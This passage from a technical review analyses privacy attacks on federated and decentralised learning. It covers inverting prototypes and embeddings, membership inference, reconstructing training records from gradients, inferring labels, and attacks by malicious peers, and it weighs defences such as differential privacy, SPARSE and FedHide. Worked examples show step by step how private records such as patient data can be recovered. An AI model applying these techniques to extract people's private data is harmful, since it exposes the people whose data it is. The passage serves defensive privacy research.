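Most designs retrain the encoder between rounds, which makes this calculation less exact. A system with a fixed, pre-trained encoder would reveal the new embedding exactly, because contributors usually send their example counts along with their prototypes.

In *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that attackers might invert prototypes but argue, like Tan and colleagues, that averaging is irreversible. They did not try to invert any themselves. They suggest that a participant with very few examples of a class could withhold its prototype, which would be unreliable anyway. Withholding prototypes would be a serious loss when an illness is rare, because every clinic might have only a few cases. In two of their three image tests, each participant had just five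 labelled images per class, so each prototype was an average of five. The server also passed individual participants' prototypes to others, who saw them much as neighbours would in a gossip network.

### Attempts to turn prototypes into pictures

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs from prototypes in a system with a server. Two of their three attacks used networks that generate images from embeddings, and they adapted the third from work on gradient inversion. None produced a recognisable picture. They suggest the attacks failed because an embedding holds less information than a gradient, averaging conceals individual images, and the network's many layers are hard to reverse.

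The experiment cannot show whether the averaging or the weakness of the attacks was responsible. Trying the same attacks on the embedding of a single image would have shown this, but Xu and colleagues report no such attempt. They judged the results by eye. In their main experiments, each contributor had about 500 images of each of its classes. If the privacy test used the same data, it is weak evidence about prototypes made from five images or one.

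*Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can reconstruct a single training image from its embedding. Participants in its system use a large pre-trained vision model to compute embeddings, then send a server each class's average embedding and the variance of each coordinate. The attacker, who had the model and the embedding of one real training image, adjusted a network until it generated a picture with a similar embedding. At most, the picture suggested the image's class. When the attacker instead started from random pixels and aimed for a vector drawn from the distribution defined by a class's average and variances, the result was shapeless noise.

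These results do not prove that averaging works, because the attack also failed on a single image, where no averaging had taken place. The embedding may have lost the details of the image, or the attack may have been too weak. The attack optimised one image at a time and, unlike vec2text, did not first learn from a large collection what a plausible input looks like.

Work on text inversion shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that embeddings are safe. Vec2text recovered 92% of the 32-token passages exactly, while two earlier attacks that Morris and colleagues ran on the same passages recovered none. A convincing test of prototypes would train an image generator on many public images and their embeddings, confirm that it can invert single embeddings, and then try it on averages of two, five and fifty embeddings.

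### Whose data are in the prototype?

Salami and colleagues obtained clearer results for membership. Their attacker had a prototype and embeddings from the same class, and tried to tell which embeddings belonged to the participant who had made the prototype. Those closest to the prototype were the most likely candidates, because the prototype is an average and each example pulls it towards itself. Each example's share of the prototype falls from a fifteenth with 15 examples to less than one per cent with 160.

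The attack was more accurate on the dataset with fewer examples per prototype. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs with about 15 examples per prototype, the attacker ranked a true member above an outsider 85% of the time. On satellite images, with about 160 examples per prototype, the figure was at most 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

On ImageNet-A, an attacker limited to 1% false alarms identified up to 30% of the members. Members made up 23.5% of the candidates, so at the 30% rate about nine in ten of the attacker's accusations would have been correct. Salami and colleagues consider the system resilient even on this dataset, because the attacker missed at least 70% of the members, but the same result would be a serious breach for a prototype built from patients with a stigmatised illness. The attacker must already have the person's record, or at least its embedding.

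The test used a server, but the calculation needs only one participant's prototype. In a gossip network, every neighbour receives that.

### Activations passed between machines

A machine in the middle of a pipeline receives activations instead of text. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, lists intermediate activations among the signals an attacker could use to reconstruct a model's inputs. These activations give an attacker more data than a text embedding does, because the machine receives a separate vector for every token instead of one for the whole text.

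In most language models that generate text, the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who knows the weights of the earlier layers can therefore recover a prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs every possible first token through those layers, keeps the one whose vector best matches the vector received, and then does the same for each later token, using the tokens already recovered. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of 50 tokens takes at most five million trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take $10^{250}$. Small rounding differences between processors would cause a wrong match only if two tokens gave almost identical vectors.

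This calculation assumes that nobody has added noise to the activations. It applies to volunteers who run a public model together, because each can download the earlier layers. During training, the weights of those layers keep changing, so an attacker who knows only the starting model would get less and less accurate matches.

An attacker without the weights could try to learn the inversion from examples, as vec2text does. Ondov and colleagues cite work from 2024 that recovered text from the token vectors of BERT, a language model. The token-by-token search would not work on BERT because each vector depends on the whole text.

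## When can exchanged gradients be turned back into training data?

Gradient inversion is a threat only where participants send gradients, or model updates from which a recipient can calculate them. The table lists the designs described earlier that meet this condition.

| Design | What participants send | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical federated learning | The gradient for each supplier's embedding | That supplier |
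| Pipeline training | Gradients for activations, and weight gradients that copies of a stage average | The previous machine, and the other copies |
| Prototypes with model weights, as in *ProFe* and *PROTEAN* | Updated weights | The other nodes, or a server |
| Shared tables of items, entities or words | Changes to the table's rows | A server, or neighbours |

### Reading the input off a linear layer

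Suppose a neuron multiplies two measurements by the weights $w$ = (0.5, 0.5), adds a bias $b$ of 0, and outputs the total $z$. For the record (2, 3) it outputs 2.5. If the correct answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is the error, 0.5. Call this slope $\delta$. The gradients for the weights and the bias are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

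In this example, the weight gradients are (1, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (2, 3), the original record. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights or the correct answer. The toy model at the beginning had no biases, and its gradients matched the patient's record only because the errors happened to be −1 and 1.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that an attacker can use the gradients of any fully connected layer to reconstruct that layer's input, whatever layers come after it. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all of the layer's inputs. If all the layers before it are also fully connected, the attacker can work back to the network's input. The only condition is that each layer has at least one non-zero error.

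Many image classifiers end with a fully connected layer whose input is the embedding. For these networks, a participant that sends the full gradient for one example also reveals that example's embedding, which an attacker can try to invert. Sharing the gradient is therefore no safer than sharing the embedding.

With more than one record, the division returns a mixture. If the same batch contains the record (4, 1) with an error of 1.5, the averaged gradients are (3.5, 1.5) for the weights and 1 for the bias, and their ratio is (3.5, 1.5). In general, the ratio for a batch is

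$$\sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

so the records with the largest errors dominate. A single sentence can have the same effect in a language model, because its linear layers process every token and add up the gradients.

An individual record can sometimes be recovered from the gradient of a whole batch. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their total input is negative, and a record that leaves such a neuron at zero adds nothing to its gradient. If only one record in the batch activates the neuron, dividing the gradient of the neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias returns that record exactly.

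### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, so an attacker can't recover the image by dividing one gradient by another. The attacker can still start with random pixels, compute the gradient they would produce, and adjust the pixels to bring that gradient closer to the one received.

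For example, suppose the single neuron has no bias, so the attacker sees only the weight gradient (1, 1.5), but knows the weights and the correct answer. The guess (2, 2) gives an output of 2, no error and a gradient of (0, 0). The guess (3, 3) gives an error of 1 and a gradient of (3, 3), which is too large. The guesses (2, 3) and (−0.4, −0.6) both give exactly (1, 1.5), and the attacker can reject the second only if it knows that the measurements can't be negative.

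Attacks on images use similar knowledge. Geiping and colleagues restrict pixels to their valid range and minimise

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, y),\, g\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

where $g$ is the observed gradient, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the label, which they assume the attacker has already found. $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the last term favours smooth pictures. The cosine compares only the gradients' directions, because a trained model's gradients are short but their directions still carry information about the image.

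With this method, Geiping and colleagues reconstructed recognisable photographs, one at a time, from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. The leakage varied greatly between photographs. The reconstructions clearly showed two pictures of fish but almost nothing of one of a black swan. When they used the averaged gradient of 100 small images, only a few of the recovered images were recognisable.

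### Why the search gets harder

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker reconstructing a batch of 64 images has to recover 196,608 numbers from a gradient no longer than the one for a single image. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error. Part of this bound grows with the square root of the batch size multiplied by the numbers per image, so quadrupling the batch doubles that part. The proof assumes that the search has a single best solution and no false ones where it could get stuck. Real networks do not guarantee this, but the experiments showed the same trend.

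Images of the same class are harder to separate because their gradients are alike. Guo and colleagues measured this with batches of four, using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. The score fell from 0.74 when all four images had different labels to 0.41 when they shared one. A clinic that treats only one or two illnesses might therefore be harder to attack than one with varied patients, though its labels alone would reveal more about its patients.

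Evidence conflicts on whether deeper networks are harder to attack. Geiping and colleagues found that their attack reconstructed images almost as well from deeper networks. When Guo and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it reconstructed a single image from a 50-layer network less well than a batch of 64 from an 18-layer one. Depth is therefore an unreliable defence. Guo and colleagues also found trained models harder to attack than untrained ones, so the early rounds of training are the most exposed.

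Participants often take several training steps before sending anything. The recipient then sees only the total change, which combines gradients computed at different weights. An attacker who knows the learning rate, batch size and number of steps can simulate all the steps for each guess at the training data. Geiping and colleagues did so for a single image and found that even 100 local steps did not reduce the quality of the reconstruction, although their network was untrained.

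Guo and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. The table shows structural similarity on CIFAR-100 with batches of 16.

| Passes through the local data | Attacker knows the settings | Attacker uses the wrong settings | Attacker treats the update as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

They conclude that ordinary federated training, with its several local steps, resists this attack by itself. But the first column does not fall as the passes increase, so most of the protection here came from the attacker not knowing the training settings. Peers who agree on those settings in advance would not have that protection.

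Averaging the updates of several participants makes it harder to reconstruct training data, as a larger batch does, if the attacker sees only the average. In a gossip network, neighbours receive each update before averaging it, so averaging does not protect against an attacker who is a neighbour.

### Words and films in a shared table

Some gradients reveal private information without any search. A language model typically stores one embedding per token in a table and looks up the rows for the text it processes. The other rows have no effect on the loss, so their gradients are exactly zero. If a hospital trains on the note "patient has asthma" and each word is one token, only three rows of the table have non-zero gradients, and anyone who receives the gradients can identify the words.

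The embedding table's gradient doesn't show the order of the words, and for a batch of notes it shows only their combined vocabulary. That may still be enough to reveal a surname or a rare diagnosis. It is harder to tell which words appeared when a model also uses the table to predict the next word, because every word is scored and so every row gets a gradient. Training methods that shrink all weights slightly at each step also change the rows of unused words.

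In a recommender, the rows represent films or products. Adding randomly chosen unrated films to each user's training set, as in the experiments described earlier, may not hide which films the user has rated. Suppose the model multiplies the user's vector $u$ by the film's vector, converts the result into a probability $p$, and trains with the usual logistic loss. The gradient for the film is then $(p - 1)\,u$ if the user has rated it and $p\,u$ if not.

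For a user with the vector (1, 2), a rated film with a probability of 0.6 has the gradient (−0.4, −0.8), and an unrated one with a probability of 0.3 has (0.3, 0.6). The gradients for rated films all point in the same direction, opposite to those for unrated films. A recipient who knows one film that the user has rated can therefore tell which of the others the user has rated. In the decentralised recommender described earlier, that recipient could be any neighbour. Several local steps would blur the pattern, because the user's vector $u$ changes between them.

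### Labels in the returned gradient

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, show why the gradient for these scores reveals the label. For class $c$, it is

$$p_c - y_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Only the true class has a negative number.

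In vertical federated learning, a supplier receives this gradient after it has passed back through the label holder's model. Suppose the insurer's model is a single linear layer that predicts whether a client will make a claim. With two classes, the two numbers in $p - y$ are equal and opposite, so the gradients for all clients lie on one line, and those for the two classes point in opposite directions. The wearable-device firm might receive (−0.8, 0.4) for a client who made a claim and (0.6, −0.3) for one who did not. If the firm knows whether one client made a claim, it can tell whether each of the others did from the direction of their gradient.

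Larger batches don't protect the insurer, because it has to return a separate gradient for every client's embedding. Adding layers to the model makes sorting by gradient direction less exact, since the direction then depends on the client as well as the label. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which one of two parties accurately recovered the other's labels. The attacker's advantage may not last through training, since the BVBench tests found returned gradients informative only in the early stages.

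Where contributors send weight gradients instead, an attacker can estimate how many examples of each class are in a batch by subtracting the sum of the gradients for that class's bias from the sum of its predicted probabilities. An untrained model with ten classes assigns each class a probability of about 0.1, so the probabilities for the digit 3 add up to about 1 over a batch of ten images. If the bias gradients for that class add up to −3, the batch contains about four 3s. These counts give the attacker the labels that most gradient-matching attacks assume are already known.

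### The dispute over practical risk

Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks under conditions meant to resemble real federated learning and concluded that none could effectively breach a client's privacy. In one test, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, who each had about 500 images and kept a fifth of them for testing. The clients trained a small convolutional network in batches of ten, so one pass through a client's training images took about 40 steps. A gradient-matching attack from 2019 produced unrecognisable pictures.

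That attack was unlikely to succeed. It used ten dummy images to match an update computed from about 400, and it treated the update as a single gradient. In Guo and colleagues' tests, treating updates this way always gave the worst or near-worst results when batches had more than one image.

The general conclusion also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' own report that one of the nine attacks, Robbing the Fed, still recovered high-quality images under realistic conditions. They discount this attack because it needs extra layers at the front of the model, which make training less effective.

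Robbing the Fed uses a layer in which each neuron responds only to images above a certain brightness. If one neuron responds above 0.5 and the next above 0.6, subtracting their gradients leaves only the contribution from images with brightness between 0.5 and 0.6. If there is only one such image, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it exactly. With 1,000 such neurons and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 images from CIFAR-10 and 61 of 64 larger photographs from ImageNet.

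Guo and colleagues divide attacks into three families. They consider gradient matching the most practical, because it needs no special access, but find its results poor. Attacks that change the model work well, but Guo and colleagues argue that clients can detect the changes. The third family uses image generators. They consider it a minor threat because each version depends on a condition that may not hold, such as the attacker having similar training data or the victim's network using an unusual type of neuron.

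In one of their control tests, a generator trained on ImageNet produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object even when random noise replaced the real gradient. Those pictures came from the label and the generator, so their resemblance to the private image was no evidence that the gradient had leaked anything beyond the label.

*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest result on batch size. The attacker is a server that chooses the model's weights but knows only the range of the clients' data. Like Robbing the Fed, the attack isolates records between two cutoffs, but it finds the cutoffs by searching over several rounds instead of calculating them from known data.

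Suppose a client has the records (2, 3) and (4, 1), and the attacker sets a neuron to respond only when the first measurement exceeds 3. Only (4, 1) activates it, so dividing the neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that record. In the next round, the attacker lowers the cutoff to 1 and both records activate the neuron. If the attacker has set the later weights so that both records have the same error, the ratio is their average, (3, 2). Doubling this and subtracting (4, 1) gives (2, 3). The attacker can repeat this for a batch of any size. When the ratio changes between two cutoffs, the attacker tests values between them until it has separated the records.

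Diana and colleagues tested this attack on records from smartphone motion sensors, using a network with two fully connected layers and 1,000 neurons in the first. From a batch of 4,096 records, the attack recovered 0.15% after one round, 32% after five, 71% after ten and 99.98% after 50. An earlier attack that also chooses the weights recovered 2.2% after 50 rounds. It relies on single cutoffs, which can isolate only records at the edge of the data. For example, if three records have values of 1, 2 and 3, no single cutoff separates the middle one from the other two.

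| Source | What the attacker can do | Model | Data behind each update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Observe gradients | Deep image classifier | 100 images, one step | A few recognisable images |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 attack | Observe updates | Small convolutional network | About 400 images, about 40 steps | Nothing recognisable |
| Guo and colleagues, Robbing the Fed | Add layers to the model | 18-layer image classifier | 64 images, one step | 60 or 61 images recovered |
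| Diana and colleagues | Choose all the weights | Two fully connected layers | 4,096 records, one step | 99.98% recovered after 50 rounds |

These results are compatible because large batches and many local steps hinder an attacker who only observes, while an attacker who chooses the weights can overcome the obstacle of large batches. Diana and colleagues have not shown that their attack works after several local steps, which they leave to future work. They suggest that a server could set a very low learning rate so that the steps have little effect.

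The attack also requires the client to trust the server. The client has to compute one gradient over all its data in every round, and the crafted model gives every class almost the same probability. A client that tested the model after several rounds would find it useless, which supports Guo and colleagues' advice to check what the server sends.

### What a neighbour can work out

A server knows the weights each client started from, so it can subtract them from the update to get the gradient. A peer receives its neighbour's new weights but not the average that the neighbour started training from. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a peer can still obtain the same view as a server, and identify three situations in which it recovers the gradient exactly.

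In the first round, peers normally start from the same weights, so the attacker knows the victim's starting point. Near the end of training, the peers' models converge, so the attacker can use its own model as the victim's starting point. In the rounds between, it can calculate the starting point if it is connected to all of the victim's other neighbours.

Suppose a victim has two neighbours, the attacker and an honest peer, and each model is a single number. In one round, the victim sends 4, the attacker 5 and the honest peer 6. The victim averages them to get 5, takes one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, and sends 4.8 in the next round. The attacker has seen all three numbers, so it knows the victim started from 5 and the gradient was (5 − 4.8)/0.1 = 2. The attack needs only two consecutive rounds, so it also works when peers keep changing neighbours.

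An attacker who doesn't know the victim's neighbours can try different groups of peers until the average of their models comes close to the model the victim sent next. This works because a single training step changes a model only slightly.

Pasquini and colleagues recovered a gradient this way in a four-person network of the kind they describe, then applied Geiping and colleagues' attack to that gradient. They show sample reconstructions from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Once an attacker has the gradient, the attack gives the same result as it would for a server, so all the limits on gradient matching apply here too.

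A peer can also choose its neighbour's weights. If the victim averages its own value of 4.8 with the honest peer's 6.1 and the attacker's value, an attacker who wants the result to be 10 sends 3 × 10 − 4.8 − 6.1 = 19.1. The attacker has to send its model last, though using the others' models from the previous round worked comparably well. Pasquini and colleagues used this "state-override" attack to give a victim specially prepared weights, and reconstructed images from a batch of 64 in the next round. A malicious peer can therefore carry out attacks that otherwise need a malicious server. Nobody has reported trying Diana and colleagues' method this way, and it would need the victim to use the same records in every round.

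Even without recovering a gradient, neighbours learn more than clients of a server do. A peer's model reflects its own data most strongly until the network reaches agreement. Pasquini and colleagues tested several networks, including one of 36 peers with four neighbours each. They could tell whether an image had been in the training data more accurately from a neighbour's update than from a server's global model, but the gap closed as the models converged. Adding connections reduced this leak, but it also makes an attacker more likely to be connected to all of a victim's neighbours.

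### Objections and later results

The claim that any neighbour has as much power as a server depends on how the network is connected. In a grid where every peer has four neighbours, two adjacent peers have no neighbours in common, so an attacker in one position can't calculate the victim's starting point midway through training. It would need more connections, or Sybil identities next to each of the victim's neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues assume that peers can connect to whomever they like, and accept that peers would be safer if they could recognise and refuse untrustworthy neighbours.

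The late stage of training also favours the attacker less than it appears to. Any remaining difference between the two models, divided by the learning rate, becomes an error in the recovered gradient. If a weight differs by 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, the error is 0.1. Gradient matching is also harder because the model is well trained by then.

*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion to Pasquini and colleagues. In a simulated network of 50 peers, each of which trained a small two-layer model, the attacker worked from sums of gradients and differences between them. The attacker's reconstructions became much worse in later rounds, while reconstructions from a system with a server stayed about equally good throughout. The early rounds were still vulnerable, which agrees with Pasquini and colleagues'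 point about shared starting weights. A peer network could therefore leak less over a whole training run but still expose the data used at the start.

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) reconstructs other peers' gradients from the messages an attacker receives over multiple rounds, then passes them to an existing inversion attack. Each round adds new unknown gradients, so the messages alone don't determine them, and the method must assume that the gradients resemble one another in specified ways. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) applies reconstruction attacks to peer networks that use secure aggregation.

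None of these experiments used a system that shares embeddings. In *ProFe*, the closest match, all the nodes tested were connected to one another, so each would receive everything its neighbours average. An attacker would still have to deal with reduced numerical precision, several local steps and a student model that learns partly from a private teacher. Removing the weights from the exchange would prevent attackers from recovering data this way, but it would also reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

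## How can shared vectors be protected from inversion, and at what cost?

Recipients can try to invert shared embeddings even when participants exchange no gradients or model weights. A contributor can make this harder by adding noise to its vectors, sending substitutes for them, sending them in pieces, or revealing only sums.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a recipient sees. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if

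$$\Pr[M(X) \in Z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in Z] + \delta$$

for every set of outputs $Z$ and every two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record. With $\varepsilon = 1$, swapping one patient's record for another makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. An attacker who starts with even odds that a patient is in the data can become at most 73% sure. One who accepts 1% false alarms can identify at most 2.7% of the members, whereas the membership attack on unprotected prototypes identified up to 30%.

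These limits hold for every attack, including ones not yet invented. Testing against a particular attack such as vec2text can't establish this.

### How much noise a prototype needs

Suppose a clinic shortens any embedding longer than $C$ to length $C$ and then averages $n$ of them. Replacing one embedding changes their sum by at most $2C$, which happens when the old and new vectors point in opposite directions, so the prototype moves by at most $2C/n$. The classical Gaussian mechanism adds independent random noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

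$$\sigma = \frac{2C}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof of this formula assumes that $\varepsilon$ is below 1. With $n = 100$, $C = 1$, $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise is about 0.097 per coordinate. Over a prototype's 512 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about $0.097 \times \sqrt{512} = 2.2$, while the prototype itself has a length of at most 1.

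The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of examples.

| Examples in the prototype | Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise, one release | Length of the noise, 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 44 | 440 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.0097 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.00097 | 0.022 | 0.22 |

The values in the last column are ten times those in the column before it because a recipient can average 100 noisy copies of a prototype, which cuts the noise to a tenth. To keep the same overall guarantee, the clinic has to add ten times as much noise to each copy. The clinic can resend the same noisy vector without adding more noise, but it has to add fresh noise whenever it recalculates the prototype.

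This much noise would make a prototype built from five patients with a rare illness useless. With 100 patients, the damage depends on how recipients use the prototype. If they take its dot product with an embedding of length 1 to get a similarity score, only the noise in that embedding's direction matters, so the typical error in the score is 0.097. The noise would rarely reverse the order of two classes whose scores differ by 0.5. It would do more harm to training that pulls embeddings towards the prototype, because the noisy prototype is more than twice as far from the origin as any real embedding.

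The calculation also assumes that the encoder does not depend on the private records. In FedProto, each contributor trains its encoder on the same examples that it averages. Replacing one example could change the encoder and therefore every other embedding, so the prototype might move by up to $2C$ however large $n$ is. The formula therefore suits a fixed encoder trained on public data. It also does not protect the example counts.

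### One example or a whole contributor

The guarantee above covers one example. If a patient has five scans in the data, protecting the patient takes five times as much noise.

Protecting a whole contributor is much harder, since replacing all of a clinic's data can move its prototype by $2C$. The noise must then be 9.7 per coordinate, with a total length of about 219, and adding more patients does not reduce it. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2025) point out in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* that many decentralised systems set their noise to protect individual records, which leaves them potentially vulnerable to inversion. A neighbour may learn almost nothing about any one patient but still learn which illnesses a clinic treats and what its typical patient looks like.

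### Noise aimed at sensitive words

The embedding of a single sentence is not averaged with others, so the same guarantee would require the noise for $n = 1$, which again has a length of about 219. Research on text usually uses a weaker guarantee, metric differential privacy, which multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the distance between the two inputs, so only similar texts must produce nearly indistinguishable outputs. With $\varepsilon = 10$ and a distance of 1, one text can be about 22,000 times as likely as the other to produce a given output. The values of $\varepsilon$ in this research are therefore not comparable with those for prototypes.

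*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a method that adds noise to embeddings, mostly in the coordinates that carry sensitive information. The user lists the words to protect, such as the names of diseases. SPARSE embeds sentences with and without those words and learns which coordinates best tell the two versions apart. If deleting "asthma" changes an embedding from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4), the first coordinate gets most of the noise.

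The table shows the results of vec2text attacks on a set of short sentences. Leakage is the share of sensitive words that appear in the attacker's reconstruction. Quality measures how well the similarity between embeddings matches human ratings, where 100 is perfect.

| $\varepsilon$ | Leakage, uniform noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Quality, uniform noise | Quality, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1% | 60.1% | 74.3 | 74.3 |
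| 40 | 48.5% | 47.5% | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3 | 34.1 |

SPARSE does slightly better than uniform noise in every row. At $\varepsilon = 20$, which hardly reduces quality, the attacker still recovers more than a third of the sensitive words. Reducing leakage to 4% lowers quality by more than half. Tsai and colleagues write that the older methods reduce leakage by only 22% at $\varepsilon = 10$, but in their table 22% is the leakage that remains. They also claim that SPARSE is consistently better across datasets, but on another set of sentences it leaked more than uniform noise at $\varepsilon = 20$ and above.

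Vec2text may also be the wrong attack for judging how well noise protects embeddings, because noise seems to disrupt it more than a much simpler attack that only predicts which words occur in the text. Without noise, the simpler attack recovered 53.2% of sensitive words, fewer than vec2text. With SPARSE at $\varepsilon = 10$, it recovered 29.6%, compared with vec2text's 19.3%.

On hospital notes, SPARSE at $\varepsilon = 10$ cut the leakage of disease names from 70.4% to 18.3%, and of words that state the patient's sex from 88.4% to 28.5%. The figures for sex measure how often the attack reproduced those words, not how well the patient's sex stayed hidden, since an attacker could guess it correctly about half the time without the embedding. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how useful the protected notes remained.

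SPARSE formally guarantees very little protection for information in the coordinates it classes as harmless. Tsai and colleagues call its guarantee comparable to that of uniform noise, up to a constant. That constant multiplies $\varepsilon$ and depends on the coordinate with the least noise. Their settings allow it to reach 1,000 in a coordinate classed as harmless.

A simpler alternative is to replace the sensitive words before computing the embedding. When Tsai and colleagues swapped each one for another of the same type, such as one city for another, quality was 64.5. SPARSE scored almost the same, 65.3, at $\varepsilon = 10$, but still leaked 19% of the words. Tsai and colleagues assume that replaced words leak nothing, although the rest of the sentence may reveal some of them. Both methods run on the sender's device before anything is sent, so neither needs a server.

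### A privacy claim without noise

In *Power Mechanism*, Vepakomma and Ponkshe (2025) release an embedding for each record in a table of data. A client trains a small network to transform the records, penalising both prediction errors and a measure of privacy loss. In a single round, the client then sends a server the embeddings that meet a chosen privacy level, and the server can train any kind of model on them.

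Vepakomma and Ponkshe claim formal differential privacy for these embeddings, but the mechanism they describe adds no noise, and their proof requires every step of the transformation to be invertible. A fixed, invertible transformation, like the first layer of the toy model at the beginning, can't satisfy the definition of differential privacy, because only one record can produce a given output, and it always does. Their theorem instead limits how sharply the density of embeddings varies across the population. Vepakomma and Ponkshe also say that their method does not keep the client's network private, and anyone who has that network could in principle run it backwards.

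In the attack test, a malicious server used similar public records to learn how to decode the embeddings. It recovered the categorical features of 0.36% of records when the embeddings were protected and 3.63% when they were not. The attack failed on 96% of records even without protection, so it is a weak test of any defence.

The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. On a dataset for predicting forest type from terrain features, a model based on decision trees reached 71.7% at $\varepsilon = 0.35$ and 85.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$, partly because a higher $\varepsilon$ lets the client send more records. A neural network trained with noisy updates instead reached 65.4% at $\varepsilon = 1$, but a neural network trained on the new embeddings did little better, at 66.8%. The comparison includes no models trained on unprotected embeddings, so the loss of accuracy from the protection is unknown.

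### Hiding a prototype among its neighbours

Park and Yun (2024), in *FedHide*, replace each prototype with a substitute that points partly towards other classes. They study a system with a server in which every client has data from only one class, such as one person's voice. Each client keeps its true prototype $w$ and shares

$$\bar w = \frac{\alpha\,w + (1-\alpha)\,d}{\lVert \alpha\,w + (1-\alpha)\,d\rVert}$$

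where $d$ is the average direction of the $K$ nearest substitutes that other clients have shared. If $w$ is (1, 0), $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the client sends about (0.66, 0.75).

Training still works despite this distortion because clients use one another's prototypes only to keep their classes apart. Each client pulls its own embeddings towards its true prototype and pushes that prototype away from the substitutes, so the substitutes only need to point in roughly the right direction. The distortion would do more harm in FedProto, because its contributors train towards the shared prototypes, and mixing in other classes would draw the classes together.

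Park and Yun measure privacy by assuming an attacker who holds every client's true prototype and matches each shared vector to the nearest one. The table shows how often the match is correct. For speaker recognition, the error rate is measured at the point where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers at the same rate.

| What clients share | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 prototypes matched | Speaker error rate | Speaker prototypes matched |
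|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prototypes, with the server only | 57.8% | 100% | 12.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 per coordinate | 46.5% | 98.2% | 14.9% | 99.3% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.5 per coordinate | 14.4% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 1.2% |
| FedHide, $\alpha = 0.1$, 10 neighbours | 57.5% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| FedHide, $\alpha = 0.01$, 20 neighbours | 57.6% | 4.3% | 15.0% | 0.8% |

On these figures, FedHide is far better than plain noise. At the strongest setting, it reduced accuracy on the photographs very little, but it raised the error rate by 2.7 points for speakers and from 9.5% to 12.9% for faces.

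The second row shows that noise strong enough to protect an example may not hide a prototype. These vectors also have 512 coordinates, and noise of 0.1 is almost exactly what the earlier calculation required for a prototype of 100 examples. That noise would have hidden any one example in such an average, but the attacker could still match 98% of the prototypes to their owners.

FedHide has no formal guarantee, and Park and Yun acknowledge that an attacker who watches the exchange might recover the true prototypes by solving linear equations. Every client receives the substitutes, and the formula suggests that an attacker who knows $\alpha$ and guesses which neighbours went into $d$ can subtract their contribution. This leaves at most two candidates for $w$, because $w$ has length 1. The matching test does not include this attack.

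Park and Yun also ran Geiping and colleagues' gradient inversion attack on four photographs. With an untrained model, the reconstructions looked much less like the originals when the client used substitutes. With a trained model, the weakest setting made almost no difference. Four images are too few to compare the settings. The clients also still send their model weights.

In a peer network, a peer could hide its prototype only among the prototypes it receives, so a peer with four neighbours may not have ten similar classes to choose from.

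### Masks that cancel in the sum

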